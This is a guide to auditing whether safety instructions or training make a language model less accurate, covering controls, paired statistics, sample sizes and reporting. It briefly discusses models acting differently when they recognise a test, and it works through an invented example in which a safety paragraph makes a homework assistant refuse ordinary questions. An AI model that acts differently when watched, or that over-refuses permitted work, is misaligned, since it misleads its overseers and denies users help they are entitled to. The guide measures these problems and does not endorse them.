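Outside monitoring can show that a model's answers have changed, but rarely whether they became less accurate or why. A controlled test can show both if the auditor can run the model with and without the change. Developers can always do this. Outsiders can do it with open models, and with any system prompt they can supply through an API.

Suppose a company runs a homework assistant and wants to add a paragraph to its system prompt telling the model to refuse to help make dangerous chemicals. The company needs to know whether the paragraph also makes the assistant worse at ordinary homework.

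### Stating the change and its limits

The auditor first writes down what the change should do and which tasks it should leave alone. If a new paragraph in the system prompt is meant to make the model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, wrong answers in algebra or history are side effects. The auditor also decides in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a question about why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. If the company decides only after seeing the results, it can excuse any loss of accuracy as intended.

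Before collecting data, the auditor should also name one main comparison and the smallest loss that would matter. This is part of preregistration, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes as best practice for AI evaluations (*Best Practice*, 2026). Naming one main comparison also limits the multiple comparisons problem. The auditor can still explore other differences, but should check any surprising ones on new questions.

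### Choosing the comparison

To test a new paragraph in a system prompt, the auditor runs the same weights with and without it. The rest of the prompt stays as users will get it, because an instruction may do harm only in combination with others, as with Claude Code's length limit. A third condition replaces the paragraph with a placebo, such as rules for writing the company's name.

Several versions of both paragraphs are better than one, because any single wording may have quirks. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) wrote three versions of every instruction they tested and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

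To measure the effect of a training stage, an audit should compare the models saved just before and just after it. The placebo is a third model, trained from the same starting point without the component being tested.

The audit needs several models of each kind, because random choices during training also affect the result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a similar problem when comparing two methods of compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs less computing power to run. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression changed which method scored higher. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs with the ingredient and three without leave a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.8 points in the difference,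 and asking more questions doesn't reduce it.

Comparing a pretrained model with a chat model is misleading because chat training also teaches the format of the test. A pretrained model may respond to a multiple-choice question by writing another question. Suppose it gives a readable letter 80% of the time and 70% of those letters are correct, so it scores 56%. After chat training, it gives a readable letter 98% of the time and 65% of those are correct. Its score rises to 64% even though its readable answers are less accurate.

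Models can also carry a answer format learned in fine-tuning into other tasks, where it can distort the results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on two tests whose answers are a single letter or word. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single character. An automated judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so a change of format looked like a loss of safety.

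Comparing two public releases, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, is worse still, because they may also differ in size, pretraining data and system prompt.

### Choosing the tasks

No single kind of test is enough, because earlier experiments found losses on some kinds and none on others.

Questions with one correct answer, such as those in MMLU-Pro, are easy to mark and available in the thousands, so they can reveal small losses in knowledge. Long reasoning problems show whether the change makes the model reason less. Both can miss problems that appear only in conversation, as the warmth experiments showed, so the auditor should also ask some of the same questions the way an ordinary user would.

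*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversation by putting notes about a user in the system prompt and asking about something unrelated. A judge scored whether the notes distorted the answer. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. This is not the rate in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that trigger the problem. Such cases are well suited to comparing two versions of a prompt.

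*PersistBench* also includes 100 cases in which the model should use the notes. Without them, a model that ignored its system prompt would look perfect. An audit of a safety instruction needs harmful requests for the same reason, to confirm that the instruction works. Small models in particular may ignore instructions. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked for an incorrect option on a reading test, the smallest Qwen3.5 model still chose the correct one for 96% of the questions it had answered correctly under the normal instruction. The largest did so for 4%. A model that ignores a new instruction will lose no accuracy from it, so its results can't show how the instruction affects models that obey.

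Agent tasks most closely resemble products like Claude Code, but they are also the most expensive to run. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle permissions, makes each comparison on 45 scenarios. With so few, only a large effect can be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. At least six scenarios must change, all in the same direction, which is a difference of 13 percentage points.

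The questions should also be neither too easy nor too hard. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend dropping questions whose marks are unlikely to change. They ran a model on MMLU-Pro ten times, with some randomness, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Removing those questions nearly halved the test but kept more than 85% of the changes in marks caused by compressing the model.

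That shortcut is risky when measuring the effects of alignment training. A model that always answers a basic chemistry question correctly may start refusing it after safety training, and the shortened test would not detect this because it leaves out questions the model always gets right. The shortened test also exaggerates the accuracy loss in percentage points, since it keeps only the questions the model answers inconsistently.

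### Fixing the settings

The temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), token limit, reasoning effort and available tools should be the same in every condition and match what users get. The token limit needs the most care, since a low one can create or hide a loss of accuracy. If the product has a low limit, a second run with a high one shows how much of the loss comes from cut-off answers.

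The amount of reasoning can vary even when the reasoning-effort setting is fixed. If a new instruction makes the model think half as long, the shorter thinking is part of the instruction's effect. The auditor should not correct for it, but should record the number of reasoning tokens, which may explain a lower score.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. Kübler and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B about 25,000 questions at that setting, then repeated the run. The marks changed on 1.3% of the questions. Switching to different hardware or serving software changed the marks on 2.4 to 2.8%, because tiny rounding errors can change which word the model picks. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points, but accuracy on one of the smaller tests changed by 0.5 points.

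The auditor should run all conditions on the same machines over the same period, with their requests mixed. Repeating one condition unchanged shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Software faults can affect scores far more than rounding errors do. In a study by Kübler and colleagues, one compressed 70-billion-parameter model scored 39 points below the original. They concluded that the serving software probably had a bug, because the drop was much smaller with different software. The drop was statistically beyond doubt, but compression was not its main cause.

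If the auditor adjusts the question format or scoring rules, they should do so using questions separate from those in the final test. The International Network calls tuning on the final test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what a model can do.

### Scoring each kind of failure separately

Every response should go into one of five groups: correct, wrong, refused, unreadable or cut off. A response can fit more than one group, so the order of the checks matters. A sensible order is to look first for a clear final answer and mark it correct or wrong, then check whether the response hit the token limit, then whether it was a refusal. Any remaining responses are counted as unreadable.

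The rule for extracting a model's answer from its output can affect the score more than the change under study. Singh scored the same set of a model's GSM8K answers with two different rules and got 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. Kübler and colleagues had to leave a mathematics test out of their 70-billion-parameter comparison because the original model scored close to zero on it, owing to a mismatch with the scoring program.

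Failed responses should stay in the analysis, because the change being tested may have caused them. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) held the question, model and output format fixed and varied only the prompt, which is the right design. They recorded how often the output had a valid format, but their main analysis covers only the output they could read. That suits a study of how prompts redirect a model's judgments, but excluding unreadable output from an accuracy audit could hide the entire loss.

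A second way of scoring multiple-choice questions helps separate what a model knows from how it formats its answers. Farajidizaji and Raina read the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as its answer, so they could score every question. If accuracy falls when the model answers in ordinary text but not by this measure, the model probably still knows the answers. The method can't replace ordinary scoring, because it gives the model no room to reason and turns every refusal into a guess.

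Human reviewers should check a sample of the automatic marks from every condition, without knowing which condition each response came from, in case the marker grades one style more harshly than another.

### Leaked questions and recognized tests

Many test questions are on the public web, so a model may have seen them in training. When both conditions use the same weights, as in a test of a system prompt, any such exposure is the same in both. It can still hide damage, because a model can recall a memorized answer even if the new prompt has disrupted the reasoning it would need for an unfamiliar problem.

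A leak into the training stage under study is more serious, because then only the later model has seen the questions. Suppose training lowers true accuracy from 80% to 77%, but a tenth of the test questions were in the training data and the model now gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.9 × 77 + 0.1 × 100 = 79.3%, which hides most of the loss.

Practice on questions of the same type can also raise scores, even if no test questions leaked. Using a placebo-trained model that has had the same practice removes this advantage from the comparison.

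Developers can search their training data for the test questions, but a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases. Writing new questions, or changing the numbers in old ones, is safer. If the loss is larger on the new versions than on the originals, the model probably answered some of the originals from memory, which hid part of the loss. Keeping the questions private keeps them usable for later audits. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, the US standards agency, has started a program that tests models on data they have not seen, though it initially covers models that process images as well as text.

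Models may also behave differently when the prompt suggests a test. This distorts the comparison if the change affects how often the model notices that it is being tested. For example, an exam question may look like a test on its own, but like a pupil's homework when it follows the company's system prompt. The International Network advises evaluators to report any cases where a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

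A more informative check is to ask the same questions both as exam items and within realistic conversations. If the new instruction lowers accuracy only in the conversations, a standard benchmark would have missed the loss. The difference may arise because the model recognizes the exam items as a test, or because the conversations use more natural wording. In either case, the accuracy measured in the conversations is what applies to users.

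### How many questions the audit needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning that if the loss is real, four audits out of five will find it. With a separate set of questions for each condition, the sample-size formula for detecting a substituted model applies here too. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, the number needed in each condition is

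n = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Asking the same questions in both conditions takes far fewer. What matters then is d, the share of questions whose marks differ between the conditions:

n = 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)².

If 6.5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3.5% change from wrong to right, then d is 10% and accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. The audit then needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009 ≈ 870 questions.

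Pairing saves more questions when fewer marks change. The audit needs about 440 questions if 5% of the marks change and about 1,740 if 20% change. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, about 34% would change and pairing would save nothing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared different models and found that pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. The factor here is 3.4 because a model usually resembles its own edited version more than it resembles another model.

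A small pilot can estimate d before the main test. Kotawala also warns against adapting a sample-size calculator made for unpaired data. With three of the five tools and formulas examined, an obvious-looking correction for pairing gives about half the number of questions needed. In one example, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

Rearranging the formula gives 2.8 × √(d/n) as the smallest loss that a test can detect with 80% power. The table assumes that 10% of the marks change and that the model answers each question once.

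| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | none |

On a 30-problem AIME, a 10% difference is three problems, and if only three answers switch between right and wrong, the difference can never be statistically significant. The more answers that switch, the larger the difference must be for a small test to detect it. In an example from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), 35 of 200 answers switched, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points.

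Repeated answers help when questions are scarce. The variance of the measured difference has two parts:

SE² = (D + P/K) / n,

where D reflects real variation in the effect from question to question, P is the randomness of the answers, and K is the number of answers to each question. Wang found that on MATH500 the standard error due to randomness is typically more than twice the one due to the choice of questions, so P is at least four times D. In that case, four answers per question reduce the variance from 5D/n to 2D/n, the same gain as using 2.5 times as many questions. It also takes four times as many answers, so new questions are the better purchase where they exist. Repeats make most sense for AIME and agent tasks.

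Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kotawala compared two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after a correction for the test's 14 subjects, because the gap was concentrated in some of them. A safety instruction about chemicals could easily produce the same pattern, causing many refusals in chemistry and none in history. The auditor should therefore report each subject separately and use a standard error that accounts for the grouping of questions by subject.

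The right interval also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The first has a narrower interval because the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. A company that wants to know how accurate its model is on users' homework needs the second, and the formulas here are for the second.

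### Analyzing an invented result

The company rounds up and asks 900 questions under three prompts, with one answer to each. These are the counts.

| Response | Old prompt | Placebo paragraph added | Safety paragraph added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 711 | 684 |
| Wrong | 162 | 167 | 168 |
| Refused | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Cut off | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Accuracy was 80% with the old prompt, 79% with the placebo and 76% with the safety paragraph. The safety paragraph's content therefore lowered accuracy by 3 points, and the remaining 1-point drop may come from adding any text, or from chance.

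To find the uncertainty, the auditor compares the safety paragraph with the placebo question by question. Suppose that 60 answers were correct only with the placebo and 33 only with the safety paragraph. The paired standard error is

√( [ 93/900 − (27/900)² ] / 900 ) ≈ 0.0107,

or 1.07 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.1 points to a loss of 0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

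Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact test that leads to the same conclusion. If the paragraph made no difference to accuracy, each of the 93 changed marks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of 60 or more losses would be less than half a percent. The test detects only losses, which makes it more sensitive to them, but the auditor has to choose it before seeing whether accuracy rose or fell.

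The company now knows that the paragraph does harm. The table shows 27 fewer correct answers than with the placebo and 22 more refusals, but only one more wrong answer. The assistant seems to have become too cautious rather than worse at the subjects. To confirm this, the company can check the individual results to see whether the assistant answered most of the newly refused questions correctly with the placebo. Rewriting the paragraph would probably fix the problem.

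Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of answered questions would have hidden most of the problem. Among responses marked correct or wrong, accuracy was 81.0% with the placebo and 80.3% with the safety paragraph. These figures cover slightly different sets of questions, so a fairer check of the model's knowledge uses only the questions it answered in both conditions.

An auditor who uses several tests has to decide in advance how to combine the results. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the questions works best when the loss in accuracy is spread across tests. When the loss is confined to one test, a procedure based on the largest drop, corrected for multiple comparisons, is more sensitive.

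### Showing that any loss is small

Suppose the company rewrites the paragraph to permit ordinary chemistry and repeats the audit on 900 new questions. This time the model gets 48 questions wrong that it answered correctly with the placebo, and 42 right that it had answered incorrectly, a net loss of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 1.4. The result is not significant, but the company can't say that the paragraph is harmless, because the data are also consistent with a loss of 2 points.

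To support a claim that accuracy stayed the same, an audit has to show that any loss is smaller than some margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a simple method for this, called a non-inferiority test. Before running anything, the researcher states the largest loss that would still count as "the same". The claim succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below that margin. The margin should have a practical basis. For example, the homework company might accept up to two more failures per hundred questions in return for safer answers about chemicals.

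Because the claim concerns losses only, the auditor can use the lower end of a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of a false assurance. Here the lower end is −0.7 − 1.645 × 1.05 ≈ −2.4 points. The new paragraph fails the test because the company hasn't ruled out a loss of more than 2 points.

The number of questions needed for 80% power, if the true loss is zero, is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / margin² = 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,550.

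Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed. A true loss of 1 point has the same effect if the margin stays at 2 points, because the true loss is then only 1 point below the margin. Suppose the company asks 1,600 new questions, and 82 answers change from right to wrong while 78 change from wrong to right. The lower limit is now −1.6 points, so the company can say that the loss is probably below 2 points.

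Singh uses this formula to calculate how many questions each benchmark needs for a margin of 2 points, based on how often compression changed the marks. The typical figures are 749 for GPQA, 1,184 for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU. GPQA needs the fewest because its marks changed least, but it has only 448 questions, so even the full set is too small. Singh presents these figures as the numbers needed to show that two scores are within 2 points in either direction, but for that stricter claim the formula gives about 60% power instead of 80%. The figures are only a starting point, because alignment training may change more or fewer marks than compression does.

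Nearly equal scores are by themselves weak evidence of no effect, because losses on some questions can cancel gains on others. In public data on compressed models, Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

A loss can also be real but small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed statistically significant differences, but all were below 5 points, within the researchers' preset margin of 10. That margin would be much too wide for most alignment audits, because nearly every loss from a system prompt described so far would fall within it.

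Auditors who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest one their data supports, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the 900-question audit, that margin is 2.4 points. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly qualifies its finding that training left a model's abilities unchanged, because its tests of 500 to 700 questions could rule out only extra changes in scores larger than about 2 to 3 points.

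### What a report must disclose

Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin set in advance or with the individual results for the tests behind it. Poor record-keeping can also make good data less useful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,000 problems in which the researchers kept the results for each condition but no record of which results came from the same problem. They couldn't make a paired comparison, and their test of equivalence was based on the averages of three runs.

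A report on an alignment tax should therefore include:

- the exact change, with the full text of the old, new and placebo prompts, or the training data, settings and number of training runs;
- the tasks that the change should not affect, the main comparison and the margin, with the date on which the auditor chose them;
- the model version, the provider, the dates of testing, the temperature, token limit, reasoning effort and tools, and the version of the test software;
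- the number of questions, how the auditor chose them, the number of answers to each, and any search for leaked questions;
- the counts of correct, wrong, refused, unreadable and cut-off responses in every condition, with the average length of the responses;
- the numbers of answers lost and gained, and the net difference in percentage points with its confidence interval;
- every comparison the auditor made, including those that showed nothing;
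- how often human markers agreed with the automatic marks in each condition;
- the result for each question in each condition, under an identifier that links them.

The auditor can publish the last item without exposing a private test by listing the marks under anonymous question numbers. Readers can still recalculate the paired interval.
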